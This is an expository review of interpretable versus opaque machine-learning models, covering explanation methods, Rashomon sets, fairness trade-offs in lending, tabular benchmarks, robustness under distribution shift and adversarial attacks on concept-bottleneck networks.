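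The result for SHAP also holds for additive models, which sum one curve per input, if each curve can be a tree of any depth. This is surprising, because SHAP reports exactly how far each curve in such a model is above or below its average at the applicant's own value. But a curve that can jump anywhere may be completely different at the next value. An applicant can learn what another year in the job would bring from the whole curve for job tenure, but not from the SHAP value alone. This favours publishing an additive model over explaining its decisions one at a time.

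A counterfactual tells an applicant more if it is the closest one possible. If the nearest approved case is 4⅓ years away, every case nearer than that is also refused, so the applicant learns the decision for a whole region of cases. But the search programs used in practice cannot guarantee that they have found the closest counterfactual. Without that guarantee, a model could approve someone with 8 years and 4 months and refuse someone with a month more.

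Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because a flexible enough function can vary locally to fit each one. Günther and colleagues prove this for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap.

These are worst-case results. They allow any function, however contrived, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce a week-long wiggle exactly where an applicant happens to be. The theorems cover tabular data and leave open whether someone who has seen many explanations could draw conclusions that are probably right. Such conclusions may be good enough for an engineer looking for bugs. A lender that has to defend an explanation in court is in a weaker position, unless it can also show how quickly its score can change. Anyone can work that out from a short formula or a shallow tree.

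### Which mistakes a counterfactual can expose

Under the definition of informativeness, learning the model's decision at one exact point does not count as informative, because a random sample will almost never contain that point. But that decision can be all a refused applicant needs. For example, the applicant may learn from a counterfactual that the model would approve the application without a missed payment, which the lender had recorded by mistake.

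In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine when such statements help. They call a decision contestable if the person receives information that gives them grounds for demanding its revocation. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove the decision wrong. Whether a counterfactual does this depends on what went wrong.

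When a model uses a forbidden characteristic directly, a counterfactual showing that a change in that characteristic would have changed the decision is powerful evidence of discrimination. Suppose a rejected job applicant, Kenji, would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. Only the second fact gives him grounds for a complaint, but a program that looks for the smallest change may report the first. A single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both as advice, which needs inputs that people can change, and as support for a discrimination complaint, which usually concerns inputs they can't.

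The relevant counterfactual may also change several characteristics at once. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every combination. With two such characteristics, each taking two values, there are three changes to test, and with five there are 31. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones.

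Sometimes a model is accurate in general but wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. This pattern is sensible for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows that the prediction depended on his diet, but only someone with the relevant medical knowledge would recognise that as a mistake.

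Counterfactuals are least efficient for finding wrong data or a miscalculated input. Aisha, another of their examples, is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her, but one about her savings would not, and nothing ensures she gets the useful one. The bank could more easily show her the record, as the expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case wanted, and ask whether it is correct, whatever model it uses.

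Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. This would make selective disclosure harder. The limit is necessary because otherwise someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. If the lender has published a short formula, the model is no longer secret, and applicants can test as many changes as they like by hand. This is an advantage of interpretable models, although applicants still need to know which changes are worth testing.

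### Why a simple model may be just as good

The advantage matters less if the formula makes many more mistakes than a neural network. Rudin expects that accurate simple models often exist. The mathematical argument for this starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

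Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all models *f* in a class whose average error on the training data satisfies

error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + θ.

If the best model is wrong about 20% of borrowers and θ is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 25%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of the class that belongs to this set. A larger set is more likely to contain a model with some other useful property, such as being short enough to read.

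One of their theorems makes this precise for an artificial case. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 possible models are good, meaning that they perform nearly as well as the best one, and that the simple models are a random selection from the 100,000. With 526 simple models, the probability that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or roughly 0.5%. If only 0.1% of all models are good, it takes about 5,200 simple models to make that probability as low.

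In practice, simple models are not a random selection, so another theorem replaces the random draw with two assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it. The second is that a small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its error. Under these assumptions, a Rashomon set large enough to hold several well-separated balls of models contains at least one simple model per ball.

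The existence of a good simple model follows mainly from the first assumption. If the error changes by at most *K* times the distance between two models, a simple model within distance δ of the best complex one is at most *K*δ worse, however many other good models there are. A large Rashomon set adds a choice between several simple models. In these theorems, "simple" means belonging to a smaller class of functions, so a linear score with 600 inputs could qualify even though nobody could follow it.

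*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise explains why large Rashomon sets are common. If 30% of the borrowers with a certain record default because of illnesses or divorces that no lender has recorded, no model can be right about more than 70% of them, and a neural network's extra flexibility doesn't help. Noise also makes a model's measured error vary more from one dataset to the next, so flexible models overfit more easily and analysts do better with a simpler class of models. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are good. The paper proves this last step for decision trees, and its calculations for trees and linear models on 19 datasets show the same pattern.

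Nobody has proved that real problems usually meet these conditions. Semenova and colleagues conjecture that they do, but explain that this is hard to verify mathematically because it depends on how many kinds of function interact with the datasets people happen to have. They tested the conjecture on 38 public datasets by running five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, all five performed within about 5 percentage points of each other, but they sometimes also performed alike when the ratio was small.

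In this experiment, a "large" ratio was about 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, a random selection would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to include a good one. The random-draw theorem therefore cannot explain the results, and the argument depends on the assumption that simple functions approximate complex ones well. The measured ratio is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many useless models the class contains.

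According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the argument for simple models holds only if there is enough noise and simple functions can represent the complex ones well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that the argument does not apply when a complicated function determines every label without noise. Recognising objects in clear photographs is closer to that case than predicting who will repay a loan is. Rudin and colleagues also concede that using very few inputs almost always reduces accuracy, although they deny that interpretability in general does. The argument gives a lender good reason to look for a simple model, but the lender can only tell whether one is good enough by comparing models on its own data.

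### What simplifying can cost

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain assumptions, for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and more equitable. Under those assumptions, choosing a simple rule so that everyone can inspect it means giving up some equity as well as some accuracy.

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, each applicant has several features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. The features fully determine an applicant's true merit, such as the probability of repaying a loan, regardless of group. Combinations of features that give higher merit also have a higher ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people. Simplifying means ignoring some features, so people who differ only in those features are grouped into one cell and receive its average score. A short decision tree also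 does this. The lender then makes loans to the highest-scoring cell first and works down. They measure efficiency by the average merit of the people who get loans, and equity by the disadvantaged group's share of those loans.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the lender can make 60 loans.

| Job tenure | Payment record | Chance of repaying | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
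|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Clean | 90% | 40 | 20 |
| Long | Not clean | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Short | Clean | 30% | 30 | 40 |
| Short | Not clean | 10% | 10 | 20 |

A simple rule looks only at tenure and picks 60 of the 100 people with long tenure at random. Other rules lead to different results:

| Rule | Expected repayments | Loans to the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure only | 42 | 24 |
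| Tenure, but disadvantaged people with long tenure and clean records go first | 44 | 30 |
| Tenure and group membership | 44 | 0 |
| Tenure and payment record | 54 | 20 |

The second rule illustrates the main theorem. The simple rule does not distinguish the 20 disadvantaged people with long tenure and clean records from riskier people in their cell. Lending to them first increases both repayments and disadvantaged people's share of loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every rule that is simple in their sense can be improved in this way. The improved rule is at least as good on both measures however many loans the lender makes, and strictly better on both for some number of loans.

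The third rule shows a different danger, that ignoring payment records can give a lender a reason to use group membership. Among people with long tenure, 73% of the advantaged applicants would repay and 65% of the disadvantaged ones, because clean records are less common in the disadvantaged group. A lender that ignores records can therefore predict better by using group membership, but all 60 loans then go to the advantaged group. A lender that looks at both tenure and records gains nothing from knowing the group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a real parallel, a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers used race to guess whether applicants had a record.

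The theorem does not imply that the more accurate of two models is fairer. The fourth rule uses all the relevant information and ignores group membership, but it gives disadvantaged applicants 20 loans, compared with 24 under the simple rule. The second rule had to use group membership to improve both accuracy and fairness, which the law may forbid when the groups are ethnic. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that institutions already take some groups into account, such as people from poorer regions, and that lawmakers should know what is lost under a prohibition.

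The theorem also does not establish how much worse a simple rule performs. If people with long tenure and an imperfect record repaid 88% of the time, the tenure rule would produce 53.5 repayments and the fourth rule 54. The tenure rule would then be well within the Rashomon set, though it could still be improved. The theorem also covers only rules that group people into cells. An additive model that uses every input is interpretable but not simple in this sense.

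Supporters of interpretable models can answer that people can challenge a rule they can see. A refused applicant who sees that the lender counts only tenure can object that a clean record should count too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves accept that interpretable rules may be easier to audit. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is only disputing an approximation, whereas a visible structure lets them challenge a specific step. Simple rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin and colleagues point to COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict re-arrest. It can require over 130 inputs, any of which someone might mistype, and appears to be no more accurate than a small decision tree with a couple of inputs.

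The reply and the theorem are compatible, because the theorem concerns a rule as it stands and the reply concerns what people may do about it. Until somebody successfully objects, the rule treats the 20 strong applicants the same as the others in their cell. The lender will then probably add the payment record to the rule, making it more complex. Visibility can therefore help people correct the inequity after it occurs but doesn't prevent it.

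### Why weights do not reveal proxies

Suppose the law forbids the lender to use group membership, but the two groups live in different postal districts. If the lender adds the district to its tenure rule, it still gets 44 repayments and makes no loans to the disadvantaged group, with a formula that doesn't include group membership. A counterfactual about ethnicity would not reveal this either, because changing an applicant's ethnicity but not their address has no effect on a model that doesn't take ethnicity as an input.

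A suspicious reader would notice a postal district in the formula, but several inputs that look harmless can together reveal someone's group too. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other answer yes to each of five questions, independently within each group. The lender can guess someone's group correctly 70% of the time from one answer, and 84% of the time from the majority of all five. If each yes earns 4 points, the formula's five weights are small and equal, so none stands out.

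For any linear score, the gap between two groups' average scores is

gap = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (average of input *j* in the first group − average in the second),

where *w*ⱼ is the weight on input *j*. The five questions together produce a gap of 5 × 4 × 0.4 = 8 points. The formula supplies only the weights, so an analyst also needs data on the two groups to say how many points each input contributes to the gap. A neural network offers no such unique breakdown.

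Even this calculation doesn't show why an input predicts repayment. Job tenure might matter because people with steady jobs find it easier to pay. Or tenure might make no difference within either group, while the group with longer tenure repays more often for some unrelated reason. In either case, a model fitted to both groups together would give tenure a positive weight, possibly the same "3 ×". To tell these cases apart, the lender has to check whether tenure still predicts repayment within each group.

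## Benchmarks of interpretable and opaque models

The Rashomon-set argument does not settle how much accuracy is usually lost by using an interpretable model. Researchers measure this by training several kinds of model on the same collection of datasets, known as a benchmark, and comparing their errors on cases not used in training. Most of these comparisons use tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a loan, and each column is a named input. In recent comparisons, the explainable boosting machine is often the most accurate interpretable model.

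### How an explainable boosting machine works

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model. It computes

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *f* with one input is a curve, and a few extra terms combine two inputs. The lender's formula is a special case in which every curve is a straight line. An EBM could also represent a pattern in which the second year in a job adds a lot to the score and the twelfth adds almost nothing.

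Suppose 80% of past borrowers repaid. The fitting program starts by predicting 80% for everyone. It then fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using only one input, job tenure. The tree might split borrowers at 5 years, because 74% of those below and 84% of those above repaid. The prediction was 6 points too high for the first group and 4 points too low for the second. The program corrects only a small part of each error, say a tenth, which changes the predictions to 79.4% and 80.4%. It then fits a tree to the remaining errors using missed payments, and continues through all the inputs before returning to job tenure.

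After many such rounds, the program adds up all the trees that used job tenure. These trees used no other input, so their sum is a single curve for job tenure. The program then looks for pairs of inputs that would explain much of the remaining error and adds terms for the best few. One such term might make a missed payment count more against someone who has just changed jobs.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the program adds up log-odds instead of percentages and converts the total to a probability at the end. A constant of 1.4 corresponds to an 80% chance of repayment. If an applicant's job tenure contributes −0.3 and a missed payment −0.9, the total is 0.2, or a 55% chance. *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (2021) explains that a person can read such a model from graphs, one for each input and one for each pair of inputs.

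LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular programs for *boosted trees*, also add up many small trees. But each tree can split on several inputs, so the trees cannot be combined into one curve per input. This also lets them represent effects that depend on three or more inputs at once, which an EBM cannot.

The graphs can still mislead. If two inputs carry much the same information, such as age and years of work experience, the program tends to divide the effect between them, and each curve looks flatter than it would alone. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found that some graphs of a similar model had pronounced bends where the training data contained no cases, so they plotted the data alongside each curve to show which parts it supports. Thirty inputs form 435 pairs, each needing its own graph, so an EBM stays readable only if it uses few of them.

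### Early claims that interpretability costs nothing

The idea that simple models do nearly as well as complex ones is older than EBMs. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a popular collection of public datasets.

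One of two later examples that became standard evidence was a list of rules that a computer had fitted to the records of defendants in Florida. It predicted re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

In the other example, a competition launched in 2018, FICO asked teams to build an opaque model of home equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team found that the accuracy of different methods varied by only about 1% and submitted an interpretable model instead.

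Rudin concluded that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a "myth". The examples support this, since a single counterexample shows that the trade-off is not necessary, but they provide much less evidence about how often it occurs. Both examples involve predicting people's behavior over the next two years, which is hard for any model. Matching one commercial product also does not show how the rule list compares with the best opaque model for the same records.

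### How far additive models now trail

Later comparisons used more datasets and better interpretable and opaque models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with five opaque ones, including XGBoost and neural networks, on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and inputs, but their advantage was smaller in later studies.

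These results predate the best *tabular foundation models*. A developer trains such a model once on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. A lender then gives it a table of past loans and a new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training. The prediction can depend on every loan in the table, which makes these models even harder to follow than boosted trees.

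*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that researchers keep updating with new methods. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between two methods, and the one with the smaller error wins. A method rated *d* points above another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their matches. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the scale gives 1,000 points to a random forest, an average of many decision trees, with default settings. *TabAbax* (2026) prints the full leaderboard as of October 2026, from which these ratings come:

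| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,514 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Overall, the ratings imply that LightGBM beats an EBM on about 71% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular beats an EBM on about 98%. An EBM beats a linear model on about 82%. The EBM trails LightGBM by much more in regression (predicting a number, such as a price) than in classification (predicting a category, such as repaid or not), though the regression ratings are uncertain because they come from only 13 datasets. The EBM rating in the table is for an average of several EBMs. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, has 1,220 points, compared with 1,368 for a single tuned LightGBM model.

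Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins but not by how much. *TabArena* therefore also measures how far each method's error is above the lowest error on each dataset, as a percentage of the method's own error. On average, the lowest error is 20.6% below an EBM's, 17.1% below LightGBM's and 4.4% below Kumo-Tabular's.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark bases the error on *AUC*. In lending, this is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.80, the average differences would put LightGBM at roughly 0.81 and Kumo-Tabular at roughly 0.83. Many lenders might accept an AUC about 0.01 lower in return for a readable model, but a difference of about 0.03 could be worth a lot of money to a large bank.

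The opaque models are also improving quickly. In an early comparison in *TabArena*, LightGBM came third, close behind two neural networks. By October 2026, it ranked 25th of 99 entries, and foundation models held the top ten places. Claims that interpretable models match the best opaque ones on tabular data therefore need recent evidence.

Additive models can also become more accurate, but sometimes this makes them harder to read. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a new additive model on the 300 datasets of another benchmark, TALENT. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 methods in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. But it includes a term for every pair of inputs, so someone reading a model with 20 inputs would have 190 pair graphs to study.

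### When the data change

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretable models with each other, including on shifted data. It uses 216 real datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for classification. The paper lists sixteen methods, but only twelve are distinct, because it counts the regression and classification versions of a method separately. They include linear models, decision trees, EBMs and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. The study includes no opaque models, so it does not measure how far interpretable ones trail them.

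On ordinary test data, EBMs ranked first in regression, followed by symbolic regression, an additive model called IGANN and a polynomial formula. In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage, but the other methods' results overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them, except that naive Bayes, a simple method, did poorly.

To simulate a shift in regression, they sorted the cases by outcome and held out one quarter at a time. For example, a model might train on the cheapest three quarters of houses and then predict the prices of the most expensive quarter. In classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. If 20% of all borrowers default, defaulters might make up 40% of the test data and therefore 13% of the training data.

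EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the best regression methods under these shifts. The polynomial formula and decision trees fell in the ranking, while LASSO, a linear model that drops unhelpful inputs, held up better. In classification, the rankings still overlapped. These results help in choosing between interpretable models, but a method can keep its rank while its errors become much larger. Withholding a range of outcomes also differs from a recession, which changes how job tenure relates to repayment.

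Dimitriadis and colleagues compared their additive model with LightGBM. They used a search program to remove a region from the middle of each dataset, chosen so that a simple method trained on the remaining cases would predict the removed ones badly. They then trained both models on the remaining cases and scored their predictions of the removed ones using *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

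The additive model's *R*² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 regression datasets. The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets accounted for more than 60% of it, and the median was 0.12. Dimitriadis and colleagues began with 40 datasets and excluded those on which both models failed or both succeeded, so the result applies only to shifts of intermediate difficulty.

The advantage plausibly comes from adding up separate effects. Suppose many past borrowers had either long job tenure or a missed payment, but none had both. An additive model can still combine the two effects, while a tree trained without that combination has less data on which to base a prediction. Dimitriadis and colleagues also credit the smoothness of their model's curves, which can interpolate across gaps in the data. This second explanation does not apply to EBMs, whose curves have steps because they are sums of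 trees.

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that simple models are safer wherever conditions change over time. One example uses 1.35 million loans from the online lender LendingClub. Between the training period and later years, AUC fell by 0.039 for a large neural network and by 0.020 for a boosted-tree model, but rose by 0.020 for a logistic regression with eight inputs chosen by experts.

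In Lukas's second example, predicting deaths in intensive care, the more stable model was the less accurate one. A neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.760, while that of a simple logistic regression stayed between 0.716 and 0.739. The network's worst result in any period was 0.740, still above the regression's best. Lukas nevertheless favours the regression because its AUC changed less. Some of the network's fall was probably ordinary overfitting, since 0.954 was its AUC in training. A hospital relying on that figure would have badly overestimated the network, but would still have got better predictions from it than from the regression.

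Lukas also reviewed ten unstable fields, including medicine and finance, and judged simple models the better choice in eight. In one of the exceptions, predicting readmission to psychiatric hospitals, the complex model performed better on the test data by using the times when patients received medication. Those times were a shortcut, because they reflected nurses' shift changes rather than the patients' condition.

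The latest opaque models lose accuracy under real shifts too, but not necessarily much. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models on three datasets. The models had to predict

- repayment of home equity loans, where the share of people who repaid differed between training and test data;
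- high levels of lead in children's blood, after training on households at a different level of poverty;
- whether people voted in the American South, after training on the rest of the country.

AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest losses on the lead data. Models that were better on ordinary test data also tended to be better after the shift. Loza and colleagues did not test EBMs or boosted trees, so their results don't show whether an interpretable model would have lost less. But if the pattern extends to interpretable models, a foundation model with a large advantage on ordinary data will often keep some of it after the shift.

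### Fairness in a credit model

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested whether interpretable models treat groups more equally than opaque ones before anyone inspects or corrects them. The data covered 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, and 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted within twelve months. Alcarva compared a logistic regression, the interpretable model, with boosted trees and a neural network.

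He measured equality with the *disparate-impact ratio*, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. If a lender approves 40% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the other, the ratio is 0.67. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates, and American regulators have long treated values below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring.

| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
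| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

The logistic regression was therefore less unequal than the network, but it still scored well below 0.8 even though it used no sensitive attributes. Among people who would have repaid, its approval rate was also 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group.

Correcting for bias affected fairness much more than the choice of model did. Alcarva tried *reweighing*, which changes how much each past case counts in training so that group membership and repayment are unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose a group makes up 30% of borrowers, and 80% of all borrowers repay. If the two were unrelated, 24% of borrowers would be members of the group who repaid. If the real figure is 21%, reweighing gives each of these people a weight of 24/21, or about 1.14. Reweighing raised the disparate-impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered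 AUC by only 0.011.

Another correction, *adversarial debiasing*, trains a model so that a second model cannot easily predict an applicant's group from its output. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. The corrected model was both more accurate and more equal than the uncorrected logistic regression, the kind of improvement Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem would lead one to expect.

These results come from a single lender, so they do not establish that more complex models are generally less fair. They do suggest that a lender worried about unequal approvals should measure and correct them whichever model it uses. Either correction requires the lender to know which group each past borrower belongs to, but not to interpret the model.

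### Who gets the readable decision

A lender that wants the accuracy of an opaque model and the clarity of a simple one can try to combine them. A *hybrid model* uses readable rules for some people and an opaque model for everyone else. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give this example for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend:

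1. If the person has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no.
4. For everyone else, use a random forest.

No rule covers defendants under 24, so they always get an opaque decision. If the law entitles them to an explanation, they have to rely on a post-hoc one, while a 35-year-old with a clean record can read the first rule.

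Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this inequality by calculating what share of each group the readable rules cover and subtracting the smallest share from the largest. If the rules decide 70% of cases in one group and 40% in another, the gap is 0.3. This gap does not depend on whether the decisions are favourable or correct.

Researchers used four methods to train thousands of hybrid models, in which readable rules decide some cases and an opaque model decides the rest. Using data about re-arrest, income and employment, they compared the share of cases that the rules decided across groups defined by age, gender and race. In some settings, the gap between groups was close to 1, meaning that the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. Gaps were usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. In the re-arrest data, one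 method generally gave African-American defendants readable decisions less often than other defendants.

Equally accurate hybrid models also differed in which individuals their rules covered. A defendant might therefore get an opaque decision only because of small differences in the training data.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues reduced the gap between groups by changing two of the training methods to reject any set of rules with a gap above 0.05 on the training data. The gap on new data fell greatly, with little effect on accuracy, and error rates often became more equal as well. The change did not make the assignment of individuals any less arbitrary. An institution that uses a hybrid model would have to check for arbitrary assignment separately, because a test of whether the model's predictions are fair can miss it.

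### Beyond the average table

Even a perfect benchmark on tabular data would reveal little about images or text. An EBM is readable because each column means the same thing in every row. A pixel at a fixed position might show sky in one photograph and a cow's ear in the next, so a curve for that pixel would explain nothing. The same is true of the fifth word of a sentence. Interpretable models for images and text first have to find meaningful parts, which can introduce errors that tabular models cannot make.

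Average performance is also a poor guide to which model will do best in a particular deployment. The ratings for classification imply that an EBM beats LightGBM on about a third of datasets, and a lender's dataset might be one of them. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which interpretable method would do best from dataset properties such as size and class balance. This worked fairly well for regression but failed for classification, which includes most credit and hiring decisions. For classification problems, they advise training several models and comparing them.

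The lender's own comparison should also reflect how it will use the model. Billa and colleagues deleted rows with missing values when preparing their data, but a lender still has to assess applicants who leave questions blank. Testing on later loans would be more informative than testing on a random sample of old ones, but it still would not show how applicants behave once they know the rules. Amsterdam, which built an EBM to screen welfare applications, had to run a pilot to learn how its model would treat new applicants.

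These benchmarks also do not test Rudin's argument that interpretable models gain accuracy when people repair them, because the researchers scored each model without revising it after training. A domain expert who studied and corrected each EBM's graphs might have closed some of the gaps, but people can also find and fix faults in data by studying an opaque model's mistakes.

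## Attacks on neural networks built to be interpretable

The benchmarks on tabular data include unusual cases, but no attacks designed to make a model fail. Researchers have tested such attacks on neural networks for images and sound. To make these networks interpretable, designers make one layer readable and leave the rest opaque.

### Concepts and prototypes

A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network that first predicts named human concepts and then computes its answer from them. For example, a network that rates the tension in a piece of music might estimate, on scales from 0 to 1, a dissonance of 0.8 and a melodiousness of 0.3. It could then compute

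tension = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59.

A musician who hears less dissonance can replace the 0.8 with 0.4, and the tension falls to 0.35.

To train such a network, developers need examples with concept labels as well as answers. In sequential training, they first fit the part that predicts concepts and then fit the final formula to its output. In joint training, they fit both parts at once by minimising

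(error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts),

where a larger λ keeps the concepts closer to the human labels. With either method, the musician can check the last step by hand, but not how the network got from the sound to a dissonance of 0.8.

A *prototype network* classifies an input by its similarity to stored parts of training examples. For a photograph of a bird, it works like this:

1. An opaque network turns each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers.
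2. The program compares these lists with the stored lists, called prototypes. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
3. It multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight for each species and adds up the results. If a wing patch has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype with a weight of 5 for waxwings, it adds 4.5 points to the waxwing score.

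People can't easily interpret a list of numbers, so many designs replace each prototype during training with the list for the closest patch in the training photographs, and display that patch. The user sees two pictures of wings and a similarity score.

### What an attack measures

Suppose a network's output were a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that moves every input up or down by 0.001 would typically change the output by about 0.001, because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each input with a positive weight by 0.001 and lower the others by the same amount. This changes the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundred times as much as the noise.

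In a real network, the effect of each input depends on the others, so the attacker proceeds in steps. Each step changes the disturbance δ to

clip(δ + η × sign(slope)),

where the slope is how quickly the network's error rises with each input, η is the step size, and "clip" keeps every change between −ε and ε. The researcher then compares the network's error before and after the attack. A large increase proves that the network is vulnerable, but a small one may only mean that the attack was weak.

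Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, argue that concept bottlenecks should reduce vulnerability to attack. They measure vulnerability by the slope of the output with respect to the input. In a bottleneck model, this is the slope of the concepts with respect to the input multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to the concepts. They expect the product to be small because the concepts filter out variation irrelevant to the answer.

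This hypothesis is reasonable but not mathematically guaranteed. If a small change in the sound moves the dissonance estimate a lot, the product can be larger than the slope of an ordinary network. Rasheed and colleagues themselves point out that one can also split an ordinary network into a part that extracts features and a part that uses them. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether training on human concepts makes the first part less sensitive.

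### An experiment with film music

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested this with networks that recognise emotions in music. Their main dataset contains 360 excerpts from 110 film soundtracks. Experts had rated each excerpt for anger, fear, sadness, happiness, tenderness, valence (how pleasant the emotion is), energy and tension. The networks had to predict all eight ratings from ten seconds of sound.

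The interpretable network is a concept bottleneck model. It first predicts seven musical qualities: melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic stability, rhythmic complexity, tonal stability, dissonance and modality (roughly, how major or minor the music sounds). It then computes each emotion as a weighted sum of them. The labels for these qualities came from a second dataset, in which musicians rated 5,000 snippets.

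Hoedt and colleagues compared the interpretable network with two opaque ones. One predicts emotions directly. The other is a control that has the same bottleneck of seven numbers but wasn't trained to make those numbers match musical qualities. If the interpretable network resisted attacks only because of its bottleneck, the control should resist them too.

They also adversarially trained versions of both opaque networks, using attacked excerpts as well as normal ones. They trained every type of network ten times from different random starting points and attacked each trained network on the tenth of the excerpts set aside for testing.

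| Network | Correlation with experts' ratings | Average error before attack | Increase in error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 0.73 | 0.10 | Large, varies widely between runs |
| Opaque, with bottleneck | 0.70 | 0.11 | Large, varies widely between runs |
| Interpretable | 0.67 | 0.11 | Much smaller |
| Opaque, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.10 | Much smaller |
| Opaque, with bottleneck, adversarially trained | 0.66 | 0.10 | Much smaller |

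The ratings run from 0 to 1, so before the attack all the networks were wrong by about a tenth of the scale. Hoedt and colleagues chart how much the errors grew under attack but don't list the values. The interpretable network's error grew by an amount much closer to that of the adversarially trained networks than to that of the opaque ones, although it never trained on an attacked excerpt. On normal music, the predictions of both the interpretable network and the adversarially trained networks correlated less with the ratings than the opaque networks' predictions did.

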